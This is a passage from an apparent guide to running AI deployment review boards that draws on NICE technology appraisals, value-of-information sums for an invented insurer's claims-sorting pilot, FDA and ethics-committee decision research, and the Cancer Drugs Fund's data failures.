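Early evidence suggests that committees are using the whole new range. *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds* (Bean, Monteil and Hewitt) compared 12 positive appraisals under the new range with 13 from April to June 2025. Four of the 12 were at the upper end of the range or above it, compared with two of the 13. The samples are very small, and the researchers, who work for a consultancy, looked only at approvals, so their figures can't show whether committees became more willing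 to approve treatments.

Andrews and Macaulay, who are also consultants, examined outcomes of every kind in *Have NICE's increased cost-effectiveness thresholds improved technology appraisal outcomes?* They found that NICE recommended 42.3% of medicines in the three months after the thresholds rose, up from 33.0% in 2025. The share of appraisals that ended because the manufacturer sent no evidence fell from 24.2% to 19.2%. Their recommendation rates are far below NICE's 91% because they include those abandoned appraisals and presumably count restricted approvals separately.

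Part of the improvement may be due to timing. NICE had paused borderline topics until it could apply the new range, which delayed some approvals from winter to spring. NICE also changed how it converts patients' answers about their health into QALYs. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that this could restrict access to some medicines that improve quality of life without extending it, while Cross and colleagues expect it to raise the measured benefit of new medicines overall. Because both changes happened in the same year, simply comparing approval rates can't isolate the effect of the threshold.

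### Answers between yes and no

A committee that is unsure about a technology doesn't have to choose between approving and refusing it. NICE once had 33 different wordings for its recommendations, and in 2024 it cut them to four types. NICE gives these examples:

| Recommendation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can be used | The evidence supports routine use | Tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, for acute stroke |
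| Can be used during a managed access or evidence generation period | The technology is promising, and the NHS may use it while someone collects specified evidence | Etranacogene dezaparvovec, a gene therapy, for haemophilia B |
| More research is needed | The technology may help, but the NHS should use it only in research | A procedure on the lining of the small intestine for insulin resistance in type 2 diabetes |
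| Should not be used | The benefit or value is too low or, for a procedure, the safety risk is unacceptable | Removing carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body in acute respiratory failure |

A "can be used" decision often limits who may have the treatment, who may give it or where. *NICE optimised decisions* counted 228 decisions from 2023 to 2025. Of the 206 that were recommendations, 101 covered only some of the patients that the company's licence allowed. An AI board could do the same by approving a claims system for burst pipes and broken windows but not for house fires.

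The two versions of temporary use differ in who pays. Managed access is for medicines and comes with dedicated funding. An evidence generation period is for devices, tests and software, which hospitals may use during that time but don't have to fund. The fracture detection tools received this second kind of approval, while the chest X-ray tools needed more research.

A board's decisions are easier to act on when it chooses from a short list of fixed answers. Michigan Medicine's AI committee can only endorse or defer a proposal, so a clinic that gets a deferral may not know whether to run a study, change the design or give up. Answers such as "use it only in a study" and "do not use it" would be clearer.

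### Research before approval or alongside it

Health economists distinguish two ways of collecting more evidence about a technology. Under "only in research", patients can get it only by joining a suitable study, whereas "approval with research" makes it available to everyone eligible while researchers study it.

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies*, set out seven questions for choosing between these two options, plain approval and refusal:

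1. Does the technology look worth its cost on present evidence?
2. Would approval commit significant costs that nobody could recover later?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could researchers do it if the technology were approved, or without approval?
5. Will other uncertainties resolve with time, such as the price?
6. Would the research bring more benefit than it costs?
7. Would approving now bring more benefit than it gives up?

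Claxton and colleagues show that the first question does not settle most cases, because even a technology that looks worth its cost may be better limited to research for a while.

Approval can make the research harder, which is one reason to wait. Patients have little reason to join a randomised trial if they can get the treatment anyway, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for one. Similarly, once the insurer's system sorts every claim, the company has no hand-sorted claims to compare it with.

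Waiting also makes sense when approval commits money that nobody can get back. A hospital that buys a scanner to last ten years and stops using it after three has wasted most of the price. Treatment can also have a large cost at the start and improve health only slowly. If the patient has a chronic condition and can safely wait, the doctor can put off that cost until the research is complete. Delay has no value for an acutely ill patient, who can't wait.

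The third reason is the cost of reversing a decision. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* mentions the time and effort of rewriting clinical guidelines and moving patients to another treatment. An organisation faces similar costs when it withdraws an AI system after reassigning the staff who used to do the job.

While researchers gather evidence to benefit future patients, today's patients go without a treatment that would probably help them. The longer the study and the more promising the technology, the more today's patients lose.

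The framework can also favour approving something that looks like poor value. Some evidence, such as the frequency of a rare side effect, comes only from widespread use. In that case, approval with research is right if the research is worth more than its cost plus the losses from using the technology in the meantime. If a technology is already in use, the cost of withdrawing it also counts in favour of approval with research, but does not justify skipping the research.

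A study's results may also come too late to be useful if the price is about to fall or a better product is about to arrive. An AI review board should ask the supplier for its release plans before starting a pilot. A six-month pilot would teach the board little if the supplier replaced the version being tested in the fifth month.

### What more information is worth

Research takes money and staff from other work, so a board needs some idea of how much an answer is worth. An answer has value only if it could change the decision. The board can estimate that value with value of information analysis, which compares the result it can expect if it decides now with the result it could expect if it learned more first.

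The value of further research is easiest to calculate if we assume the research would remove all the uncertainty. No real study does that, so the result is the most that any study could be worth. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* calculates this maximum for a device that repairs complex bulges in the aorta, the body's main artery. Surgeons had no randomised trials to rely on, and the economic model was very uncertain. But few patients need the device, so perfect information would have been worth only about £11 million across the UK, at £20,000 per QALY.

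A large, long trial would therefore have cost more than it was worth. Most of the uncertainty was about how many patients died from the operation itself, and researchers could settle that with a short trial or a well-designed observational study. The analysis supported use only in research. A board can follow the same reasoning without the mathematics by asking which single fact would most likely change its decision and looking for the cheapest way to learn it.

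### The claims system as a sum

Invented numbers for the home insurer's proposal can show how the method works. The board thinks there is a 60% chance that the claims system will work in this company. If it works, the company gains £2.0 million a year after running costs. If it doesn't, the company loses £1.5 million a year to mistaken payments and rework. The supplier's contract lasts three years.

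Suppose the board has to choose once and can't change its mind. Approval gains £6.0 million over three years if the system works and loses £4.5 million if it fails:

0.6 × £6.0m − 0.4 × £4.5m = £1.8m

Refusal is worth nothing, so the board should approve, despite a 40% chance of losing £4.5 million.

If the board could learn in advance whether the system works, it would approve only a working system, and the expected value would be 0.6 × £6.0m = £3.6m. Perfect information therefore adds £1.8m, so the insurer should pay no more than that for a test.

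A pilot costs much less. The insurer could use the system on 10% of claims for six months, at a cost of £0.1 million, and learn whether it works. During those months it would gain or lose a tenth of the usual amount, which averages out at a gain of £0.03 million. If the system works, the insurer uses it for all claims in the remaining two and a half years and gains £5.0 million:

£0.03m + 0.6 × £5.0m − £0.1m = £2.93m

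The pilot is worth £1.13 million more than irrevocable approval.

The head of claims might reply that the insurer could learn just as much by using the system for every claim from the start, spending the £0.1 million on monitoring, and stopping after six months if the system fails. The full savings would then begin immediately. But if the system failed, the insurer would also have to pay the cost of reversal, R, which would include retraining team leaders to sort claims by hand and correcting the claims that went wrong.

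| Option | If the system works (60%) | If it fails (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve irrevocably | +£6.0m | −£4.5m | £1.8m |
| Pilot, then decide | +£5.0m | −£0.175m | £2.93m |
| Deploy fully, monitor and stop if it fails | +£5.9m | −£0.85m − R | £3.2m − 0.4R |

Full deployment beats the pilot only if R is below £0.675 million. If R is £0.3 million, full deployment is worth £3.08 million, and the head of claims is right. If R is £1 million, it is worth only £2.8 million, and the board should insist on the pilot.

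The insurer partly controls R. If it keeps two team leaders in practice at sorting claims and negotiates a contract it can end after six months, reversing the decision becomes much cheaper. The board should also count the cost of those precautions.

The 60% is a guess, and board members may disagree about it. They can each write down a probability before the discussion and see whether the differences would change the decision. The pilot is better than both irrevocable approval and refusal at any probability between about 3% and 81%, so members whose estimates fall within that range can disagree about the system's prospects and still agree on the pilot. At 30%, for example, irrevocable approval would lose an expected £1.35 million, while the pilot would gain an expected £1.38 million.

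### When nobody stops a failing system

The case for full deployment depends on the insurer stopping a failing system after six months. It might not, because by then the head of claims will have praised the system to the directors, the team leaders will have other jobs, and somebody will say that the next update will fix the problem.

Let s be the probability that the insurer stops a failing system. If it doesn't stop, it pays no cost of reversal but loses another £3.75 million over the remaining two and a half years. With R at £0.3 million, the expected value of full deployment is:

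£3.2m − 0.4 × [s × £0.3m + (1 − s) × £3.75m] = £1.7m + s × £1.38m

Full deployment is worth more than the pilot's £2.93 million only if s, the probability that the insurer stops a failing system, is above about 0.89. At s = 0.5, it is worth £2.39 million. Even if reversal were free, the insurer would have to stop a failing system at least 82% of the time for full deployment to match the pilot.

Few organisations could honestly promise 89%. The Quebec hospital assessors judged technologies already in use much more favourably than new ones, even though they were professionals with no stake in the product. A board that wants to rely on stopping a deployment should agree in advance on the figure that would trigger the stop and name the manager who will switch the system off.

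The calculation generously assumes that the pilot always gives the right result and that the insurer always follows it. If the pilot gave the wrong result one time in ten, whether or not the system worked, its value would fall to £2.48 million, which is still much better than irrevocable approval.

Whether the insurer acts on bad results matters more to the comparison. If it is as likely to ignore a bad pilot as to leave a failing system running, the pilot loses its advantage, and with R at £0.3 million, full deployment comes out ahead for any value of s. The argument for the pilot therefore depends on people finding it easier to refuse an expansion than to remove a system everyone uses. This is plausible because most staff still work the old way after a pilot, and the default is to continue doing so. But it would not hold in a company that has already announced the rollout date.

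The example also ignores discounting, which makes money in the third year worth a little less than money in the first, and it gives a £1 million loss the same weight as a £1 million gain. It sets the value of refusal at zero, but if the same data scientists could instead build something worth £2 million to the company, irrevocable approval, worth £1.8 million, would be a mistake.

A supplier is usually more confident in its product than the buyer is, and a contract can use that difference. Towse and Fenwick (2022) argue that payers and drug companies often overlook this reason for sharing risk. Suppose the supplier thinks the claims system has a 90% chance of working and offers to refund £1 million if it fails. By the supplier's estimate, the refund has an expected cost of £0.1 million, but it is worth £0.4 million to an insurer that sees a 40% chance of failure. Both sides should like the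 deal, as long as they agree beforehand on how to measure failure. However, the refund protects only the insurer, not a customer whose claim for a burst pipe was delayed by a week.

### Harms that should be limits

A board that judges a deployment by its net benefit assumes that a large enough saving can outweigh any harm. That is reasonable for staff time and small delays, but wrong for some harms, especially if the people who suffer them get none of the savings.

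The law already sets some limits on weighing benefits against costs. NICE's committees can accept a higher incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) when a technology would substantially reduce health inequalities, so they partly treat inequality as something to weigh against cost-effectiveness. NICE also has separate duties under equality and human rights law, and even a very low ICER doesn't excuse a breach of them. Likewise, an insurer whose system unlawfully discriminates against disabled customers can't defend it by pointing to £2 million in savings.

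Claxton and colleagues observe that refusing a technology, or allowing it only in research, may be right even when it is free, if there is serious doubt about whether it works or does harm. Suppliers often offer AI features free for a trial period, and a board may feel that it has nothing to lose by saying yes, even though customers or patients could be badly affected.

The objection to limits is that they hide a trade-off, since both systems and people make mistakes. A rule that the claims system must never put an urgent claim in the standard queue would leave team leaders in charge of sorting claims even if they made twice as many such mistakes as the system. A sensible limit is therefore based on how well people do the same task. If team leaders put 8% of urgent claims in the wrong queue, the board could require the system to do no worse.

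The board can also work out what a limit costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system would save money but breach the limit, which leaves a 50% chance that it saves money and stays within it. The insurer would now stop the system in the first case, so the pilot's expected value falls from £2.93 million to £2.43 million, an average cost of £0.5 million. Some directors may think this is too much to pay to protect a few customers, and it is better for them to tell the board than to relax the limit quietly later.

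Checking a limit may take more data than checking the savings. If the insurer receives 40,000 online claims a year and 2% are urgent, a six-month pilot on 10% of claims would include about 2,000 claims, only 40 of them urgent. That is too few to measure the error rate on urgent claims precisely. The pilot might show whether the system saves money but not whether it meets the 8% limit, so the insurer would also need the larger test on stored urgent claims.

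Some harms justify limiting how many people are exposed to them. The pilot puts a tenth as many customers at risk as full deployment does in the same six months. The expected values in the table include this benefit only if someone has assigned a monetary value to the harm to customers. The smaller exposure is a good reason for the insurer to prefer the pilot when the two options are otherwise close.

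### Scoring by several criteria

Many organisations would rather score a proposal on several criteria, give each one a weight and add up the results. The method looks fair and lets every department see its own concern in the total. Here is how it might work for the claims system and for the simple rule that sends small claims to the fast queue, with scores out of ten:

| Criterion | Claims system | Simple rule |
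|---|---|---|
| Savings | 9 | 5 |
| Speed for most customers | 8 | 6 |
| Safe handling of urgent claims | 2 | 8 |
| Total with weights of 40%, 30% and 30% | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Total with weights of 30%, 30% and 40% | 5.9 | 6.5 |

With the first set of weights, the claims system scores highest even though it handles urgent claims badly, because its high savings make up for its poor safety. Moving ten percentage points of weight from savings to safety reverses the result. A manager who knows the scores before the board agrees on the weights can probably find weights that favour the option they prefer.

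A board that uses scores can also count the same benefit twice. Faster sorting reduces staff costs and shortens the wait for payment, so it raises two of the three scores. The board also can't tell from a total of 6.6 whether the project is worth £1 million or what else the money could be used for.

NICE uses weights sparingly. A committee can multiply the QALYs from a medicine by 1.2 if the patients would otherwise lose 85% to 95% of their remaining health, and by 1.7 if they would lose more. An absolute loss of at least 12 QALYs also qualifies for the 1.2 weight, and a loss of at least 18 qualifies for the 1.7 weight. At £25,000 per QALY, the 1.2 weight raises the net health benefit of the treatment that adds 0.5 QALYs for £14,000 from −0.06 to +0.04. Other patients would still lose more health than the treatment provides, but the committee has judged that health gains for severely ill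 people deserve extra weight.

NICE requires the results both with and without the weighting, so that anyone can see how much the weighting changed them. The same practice would suit an AI board. It can first remove any option that breaches a limit, then set out the rest side by side in natural units such as pounds, hours and misplaced claims. If members still want to give one group of people extra weight, they can show the decision with and without that weight.

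## Running the meeting and giving reasons

A board with sound evidence and a careful calculation can still decide badly if one member talks too long or the others go along with the first opinion they hear. NICE guards against this by having several groups check the same case in turn. Research on its committees and similar panels gives some idea of which precautions help.

### A NICE appraisal from start to finish

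The table follows one medicine through a standard appraisal, using the periods in NICE's manual.

| Stage | Time | Error the stage can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The company submits its case | 56 days | NICE overlooks a benefit the company knows about |
| NICE and the external assessment group ask for missing analyses | 21 days to ask, 14 to reply | The submission has gaps or doesn't fit the scope |
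| The group writes its critique, and the company checks the facts | No fixed period | The company's economic model is too optimistic |
| NICE decides how the case should proceed | Normally 14 days | A simple case takes up a full meeting |
| The committee questions experts, assessors and the company in public | One meeting | Members misread the evidence or don't know how the treatment works in practice |
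| The committee deliberates in private | Same meeting | Members ignore a secret discount or soften their views in front of the company |
| NICE consults on draft guidance, if necessary | 21 days to issue it, 28 for comments | The committee has missed or misinterpreted evidence |
| The committee meets again, and NICE issues the final draft | Usually 35 days after the meeting | The first answer doesn't stand up to the comments |
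| The organisations NICE consulted may appeal | After the final draft | A mistake has survived every earlier stage |

The fixed periods add up to 189 days with a consultation and 140 without one. The critique, the wait for a meeting and any appeal take further time. Drug companies told the ABPI about 112 appraisals that ended between August 2022 and May 2025. They reported delays during 57 and late final guidance in 47, including 13 where it was more than a year late. Medicines averaged 1.62 committee meetings each, excluding those that went through the simplest type of appraisal.

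A senior officer of the company, usually the medical director, must sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the trial data the appraisal needs. The company must also allow regulators to give its trial data to NICE. Without these requirements, the company could leave out a disappointing trial and the assessors might never hear of it. An organisation buying an AI system could ask the supplier to sign a similar statement covering every test it has run on the version it is selling.

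The committee members who introduce the topic also present the company's product at the meeting. The company's representatives only answer questions and correct factual errors. Doctors and patients help interpret the evidence but don't usually give presentations. If the executive who wants an AI project also presents it, the person with the most to gain chooses what everyone else sees. A board can easily have one of its own members present the project instead.

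NICE normally consults on draft guidance only when the committee wants to refuse a medicine, restrict it more than the company and experts expected, or ask for more data or clarification. Consultation therefore protects companies and patients from a mistaken refusal better than it protects the NHS from a mistaken approval. An AI board may need to guard more against mistaken approvals, because the customers or job applicants a system could harm are rarely at the meeting where the board approves it.

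Some low-risk medicine reviews never reach a full committee meeting. A small group of members reviews the evidence and can recommend the medicine, but if it can't reach a recommendation, the case goes to the whole committee. Similarly, two or three members of an AI board could approve routine proposals between meetings and refer any they doubt to the full board.

### How predictable NICE's decisions are

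If committees apply their criteria consistently, an outsider who knows the evidence should be able to predict most decisions. In *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014) tested this on every appraisal NICE had completed by the end of 2011. They divided 229 appraisals into 763 decisions, each about one technology for one group of patients, and used logistic regression to estimate how different factors changed the odds of approval. Each analysis included only decisions with a usable cost-effectiveness ratio, about 430 in total.

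The cost-effectiveness ratio alone correctly predicted 82% of these decisions. In the model that predicted best, a technology costing £27,000 per QALY had a 25% chance of rejection, rising to 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000. NICE's official range at the time was £20,000 to £30,000, so either its committees were more generous than the range suggested, or they considered benefits that the researchers couldn't measure.

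A model with all the other factors but no cost-effectiveness ratio still predicted 73%, which makes the 82% less impressive. Of those other factors, the type of disease had the clearest effect. A treatment for respiratory disease had an even chance of approval at about £20,000 per QALY, compared with £46,000 for cancer and £56,000 for diseases of the muscles and bones. Dakin and colleagues couldn't tell whether committees valued these patients differently or the treatments differed in some other way. They found no significant difference between committees, or between treatments with and without a submission from a patient group.

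The researchers tested their models on the same decisions they had used to build them, which tends to make predictions look better. They also had to leave out many decisions, including 161 that committees made on clinical grounds or for lack of clinical evidence. Thirteen drug companies paid for the study. A later paper, *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs*, found that NICE was significantly more likely to recommend a cancer drug if its studies had a low risk of bias, so the quality of the evidence probably matters too.

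Committees can also be inconsistent in a way that these predictions miss. A committee chooses which assumptions to accept before it arrives at a cost-effectiveness ratio, so two committees could apply the same threshold to ratios based on different assumptions. Companies told the ABPI that committees differ in how they handle uncertainty. In seven of 35 appraisals, companies also complained of "double counting", in which the committee made cautious assumptions and then applied a stricter threshold because the evidence was uncertain. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the mistake is easy to make. A board that has already reduced a project's estimated savings because it distrusts the supplier should not demand a larger return for the same reason.

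### How members handle uncertainty

For *Still elegantly muddling through?*, Calnan, Hashem and Brown followed three medicines through three NICE committees between 2012 and 2014. They observed nine of the ten meetings and interviewed 41 people, including committee members, experts and company representatives. The committees approved one medicine with conditions and rejected the other two.

Members had more to read than they could manage. One had started reading the assessors' critique first because it summarised the company's case. This saves time, but it means the reader first sees the company's argument as the assessors describe it. In one highly technical discussion, many members said nothing, and the chair had to ask a speaker to use plain English. Members often relied on whichever colleague seemed to understand the economic model, or quietly asked a neighbour whether they had understood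 it correctly.

They also found ways to stop worrying about questions they couldn't answer. Some concentrated on what they could be fairly sure of, and one assessor spoke of "gut feeling". The chair could steer the committee towards a decision when members might have preferred to ask for more analysis. Patients' accounts were particularly difficult. One member said colleagues either dismissed the emotional arguments completely or let them dominate.

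Calnan and colleagues studied only three appraisals and did not try to judge whether the committees decided correctly. Some reliance on experts is sensible, but it becomes risky when everyone relies on the same person without realising it. On an AI board, this person will often be the only data scientist. The chair could ask the data scientist to explain the main weakness of the evidence in plain words, then ask a nurse or claims handler to repeat it back.

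### Voting one at a time or all at once

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and devices. Until August 2007, members voted aloud in turn, each giving reasons, so those who voted last knew how the others had voted. After that, the FDA had everyone vote at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and explain their votes afterwards.

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou compared 563 meetings from before and after the change, covering 1,091 votes:

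| | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 45% | 26% |
| New drugs that committees recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Recommended and approved drugs later withdrawn for safety or lack of effect | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later needed one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |

A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety warning on a drug's label. Committees did not become stricter overall, but fewer of the drugs they recommended later caused serious problems.

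Unanimity probably fell partly because members stopped copying each other. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) estimated that about half of FDA panellists were willing to vote against their own judgement if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that panellists did so in 9% of votes cast in turn. Chan and Markou found that the discussion before the vote also changed. Members covered a wider range of subjects, shared the speaking time more equally and asked each other more questions, which accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. Members who know they won't see anyone else's vote have more reason to find out beforehand what the others know.

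The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on voting. Every committee changed its procedure at the same time, so the researchers had no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. Problems with newer drugs have also had less time to appear. When the researchers allowed for this, the fall in boxed warnings remained significant, but there were too few withdrawals to draw a conclusion.

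The seating plan can still have an effect when members vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of split votes on an FDA heart device panel, found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If they were simply copying earlier speakers, they would be in the minority less often, so the cause is unclear. Varying who speaks first is still an easy precaution.

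FDA advisers are outsiders who meet in public and can return to their own jobs afterwards. On a company board, by contrast, junior members may follow a senior colleague. They may also vote strategically, for example to help a department whose support they need. Hiding votes until everyone has voted would reduce deference to senior colleagues but not strategic voting. The rule takes almost no effort to apply, and members should know about it before the discussion starts.

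### The same proposal before different boards

Research ethics committees decide whether studies involving people may go ahead. They resemble AI review boards in some ways, since in both a mixed group reads a written proposal and judges whether its benefits justify its risks. Researchers have twice tested whether UK committees give the same answer to the same proposal.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent 12 committees the same plan for a trial comparing two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions. The committee members didn't know about the test. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two official exercises in which the committees did know. The last column below is calculated from the numbers of favourable and unfavourable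 answers.

| Proposal | Committees | Approved or asked for changes | Rejected | Chance that two of the committees disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding during transfusions | 12 | 9 | 3 | 41% |
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 | 5 | 39% |

All three committees that rejected the feeding trial objected to its opt-out consent, which would enrol babies unless their parents refused. They had the same facts as the other nine but disagreed about a principle. An organisation can settle some questions of principle in advance, such as whether it must tell customers that AI has sorted their claims. Otherwise the answer may depend on who attends the meeting.

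The committees' reasons varied even more than their decisions. In the herbal medicine exercise they raised 130 different themes, but only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why some committees had rejected the study when others with similar concerns had asked for changes.

These figures may not represent ordinary practice. Only 27 of the 88 committees that Gale's team approached through the regulator agreed to take part, and the committees in the official exercises couldn't question the researchers. Disagreement may also be greater over ethics than over whether a system saves money. But a company with a single board has no second opinion to compare with the board's, so inconsistency can go unnoticed. Once a year, the company could split the board in two, give both halves the same proposal and compare their answers.

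### A procedure for an organisation's board

The evidence suggests a fairly simple way to run the meeting. A few days beforehand, each member privately writes down their preferred answer, their estimate of the probability that the system will work, and their biggest doubt. The chair circulates the doubts but not the answers. Members can then discuss everything they know without learning how anyone intends to vote. They vote simultaneously and give their reasons afterwards.

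Nobody has tested this exact combination in a company. Members may become attached to an answer once they have written it down, so the chair should keep the notes anonymous and remind them that they can change their minds. If nobody ever does, the meetings are probably too short or the papers too leading.

The board should also give a reason whenever it departs from its own criteria. *NICE and Fair?*, a study of NICE's policies from 1999 to 2018, describes NICE's newer rules, including the explicit threshold, as more rigid than its earlier broad principles. Rigid rules are less of a problem for an AI board if members can make exceptions openly. If the board makes the same exception three times, it should probably change the rule.

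A searchable record of past decisions makes those exceptions visible. Gale and colleagues called for one for UK ethics committees. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports complaints from researchers elsewhere that, without such a record, each new ethics board invents many of its own rules. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* describes how the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which reviews the use of medical records in England and Wales, has built up precedents from its cases. A board that follows precedent may keep repeating an early mistake. It should have to explain why it treats two similar proposals differently, but it should not have to repeat a decision it now thinks was wrong.

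People whose proposals are rejected also need a way to appeal. Gale and colleagues suggest that researchers with a strong case resubmit their study to another committee, as official guidance allows. This can rescue a good study, but it also rewards persistence. In their experiment, 9 of the 11 other committees would have approved a plan that one had just rejected. An appeal inside a company should therefore test the board's original reasons rather than have a new group vote again. A senior person who did not take part could check whether the board got a fact wrong, broke its own procedure or reached a conclusion that its reasons don't support. An applicant with new evidence should submit a new application. Staff who will have to use the system, or who speak for the people it affects, should also be able to appeal against an approval.

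The board also needs a deadline, since a sponsor who waits six months for an answer will be tempted to go ahead without one. NICE's timetable is too slow for software that may change twice before a decision. The ethics committees in Gale's study took a median of 14 working days from meeting to final decision, including cases in which they exchanged letters with the researchers, although the official clock stopped while the researchers prepared their replies. An AI board could reasonably aim for 30 working days from a complete application. If it misses the deadline, the proposal should go to a named executive with an explanation. It should not be approved automatically, because that would encourage sponsors to submit difficult proposals when the board is busiest.

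### Openness, commercial secrets and candour

People affected by a decision can't challenge it properly if they don't know the reasons, but suppliers have legitimate secrets. NICE lets a company hide a confidential discount and any figures that would reveal it, but not a study's methods, criticism of the company's trials or opinions that have no data behind them. A company must explain each redaction, and if it doesn't send the required checklist, NICE treats none of the material as confidential.

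When a discount is secret, NICE may say only whether the cost per QALY is above or below an acceptable level, so outsiders can't check the calculation. A company board could likewise keep a supplier's price secret but tell staff which version of the system it tested, on how many cases, and how often the system made mistakes. If the supplier won't disclose the error rate even to board members, the board should treat the evidence as missing.

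Committee members can be blunt in public, although candour is the usual argument for meeting in private. In a closed NICE session that Calnan and colleagues observed, a member wondered whether the company had picked unusually suitable patients for its trial. In an open meeting about the same medicine, a member said that the uncertainty "fills me with horror". Discussions in FDA committees became broader after 2007, even though the committees publish full transcripts and each member's vote.

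Outside experts probably risk less than employees do by speaking frankly in public. For most company boards, the best compromise is to discuss and vote in private, then share the reasons and the vote count with staff without saying who voted which way. The reasons should include the strongest objection, even if only one member held it.

### A model decision record

A useful record can fit on one page. This one continues the invented example of the home insurer, whose board advises the head of claims:

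| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Use version 3.2 of the supplier's system to sort new online home claims into fast and standard queues |
| Dates | Complete application 1 June, meeting 22 June, recommendation 24 June |
| Recommendation | Pilot on 10% of claims for six months |
| Vote | Seven for the pilot, one for full use, one for refusal |
| Main reason | Members' private estimates that the system would work ranged from 35% to 80%. The pilot has a higher expected value than refusal or irrevocable approval throughout that range. |
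| Limit | The system may put no more than 8% of urgent claims in the wrong queue, the same rate as team leaders. |
| Departure from the criteria | The local test included 40 urgent claims, and the board normally requires several hundred. It accepted fewer because team leaders will check every pilot claim on the day it arrives. |
| Strongest objection | Customers who write poor English may wait longer. The local test was too small to rule this out. |
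| Similar decisions | The board refused a system for motor claims last year because nobody had time to check its output. Here the claims operations manager has set aside two hours a day. |
| Withheld from staff | The supplier's price |
| Reply and appeal | The head of claims replies in writing by 1 July. Anyone affected may appeal to the chief risk officer by 15 July. |

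## Approving on condition that evidence is collected

The home insurer's board recommended a six-month pilot, so the main decision must wait for the results. Health care organisations often give similar answers. The Alberta programme, which assessed surgical technologies in Calgary, received 68 requests and decided 50 of them itself. It gave 35 of those 50 (70%) a conditional answer, either restricted use with a clinical audit or use in research only.

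According to Gagnon and colleagues, full approval could depend on a training protocol, funding or a review of patients' outcomes. A hospital can write the protocol and secure the funding before the first operation, but it can review outcomes only after surgeons have started using the technology, when they may be reluctant to give it up.

A condition can also be a polite way to avoid refusing. In the Austrian study by Zechmeister and Schumacher, decision makers conditionally accepted technologies that the assessors had not recommended in 40% of the reports. Some may have had a sensible plan for collecting the missing evidence, while others may have wanted a compromise with the technology's supporters. Telling the two apart requires checking later whether the evidence arrived and whether anyone acted on it, which researchers have done in England and the United States.

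### NICE's rules for managed access

A NICE committee considers managed access only after deciding that it can't recommend a medicine for routine use. Under NICE's manual, the medicine must plausibly be cost-effective at the price the company has agreed, and new evidence must be able to settle the committee's doubts well enough to support a recommendation. Collecting that evidence must also be feasible within five years, without an undue burden.

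These tests exclude a medicine that would be poor value even if its trial results held up, because more data wouldn't help it. They also exclude doubts that data can't settle, such as a disagreement on a company's board about whether software should rank job applicants at all.

The company has to plan the data collection before the committee meets. Its proposal sets out the main clinical uncertainties, the outcomes that could settle them, the data sources, the study length and how the results would enter the next appraisal. NICE then asks doctors, patients and the holders of NHS data whether the plan would work. It also checks whether collection can start as soon as patients get the medicine. NICE sends its assessment to the committee 28 days before the meeting.

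The company must also propose commercial terms. The committee bases its recommendation on a temporary price that reduces the risk to the NHS.

An oversight group then monitors each agreement. Its members come from NICE, NHS England, the company and the organisations that hold the data, and NICE may add doctors and patient groups if the agreement is complicated. The group reads regular progress reports and passes serious problems to a more senior group. Agreements longer than two years may also have an interim review, after which data collection can continue, change or lead to an early decision. In exceptional cases NICE can withdraw the guidance at that point, for example if the new data contradict the assumptions behind the original recommendation.

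When the managed access period ends, NICE appraises the medicine again and must decide whether the NHS should use it routinely. The committee can't choose managed access a second time. If the company sends no evidence, NICE withdraws its guidance, and the company must still hand over the data it collected and explain its decision at a meeting with doctors and patient groups. If NICE rejects the medicine, the NHS stops offering it to new patients.

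The rule is similar for devices and software. In a technology appraisal, NICE can't grant a second evidence generation period for a use that has already had one. This would apply to the fracture detection tools if NICE put them through a technology appraisal after their two years end.

### The Cancer Drugs Fund before 2016

England learned the need for such rules from the Cancer Drugs Fund, which the government set up in October 2010 to pay for cancer drugs that the NHS did not routinely provide. By March 2015 the fund had cost £968 million and approved treatment for more than 74,000 patients, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015). In the last two of those years, about half of the patients got drugs that NICE had already appraised and not recommended.

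The health department knew from the start that it needed data on how patients fared, and it planned to collect the data from April 2012, but it did not require hospitals to send them until April 2014. In 2013–14 the national chemotherapy dataset was missing about half of the patients whose drugs the fund paid for. A year later all the hospitals were reporting, but the dataset did not identify which patients the fund had supported.

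The records were incomplete. In 2014–15, 93% had no summary of the outcome, 70% had no date for the end of treatment, and 52% did not give the stage of the disease at the start of treatment. Some of the patients with no end date may still have been in treatment.

The National Audit Office concluded that nobody could evaluate the fund's effect on survival. It cited academic research suggesting that patients gained about 3,000 QALYs in 2013–14, when the fund cost £231 million, or £77,000 per QALY. The researchers thought other NHS services could have produced five times as much health with the same money. But they had to assume that the drugs extended life by three months on average, because the fund had no results of its own.

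The fund paid for the drugs whether or not the data arrived, so hospitals and companies lost nothing when records were incomplete. From the beginning, officials could remove drugs from the fund, but they did not use this power to control costs until March 2015. Applications for some drugs then rose before the removal date, and company appeals delayed other removals.

### Results since the reform

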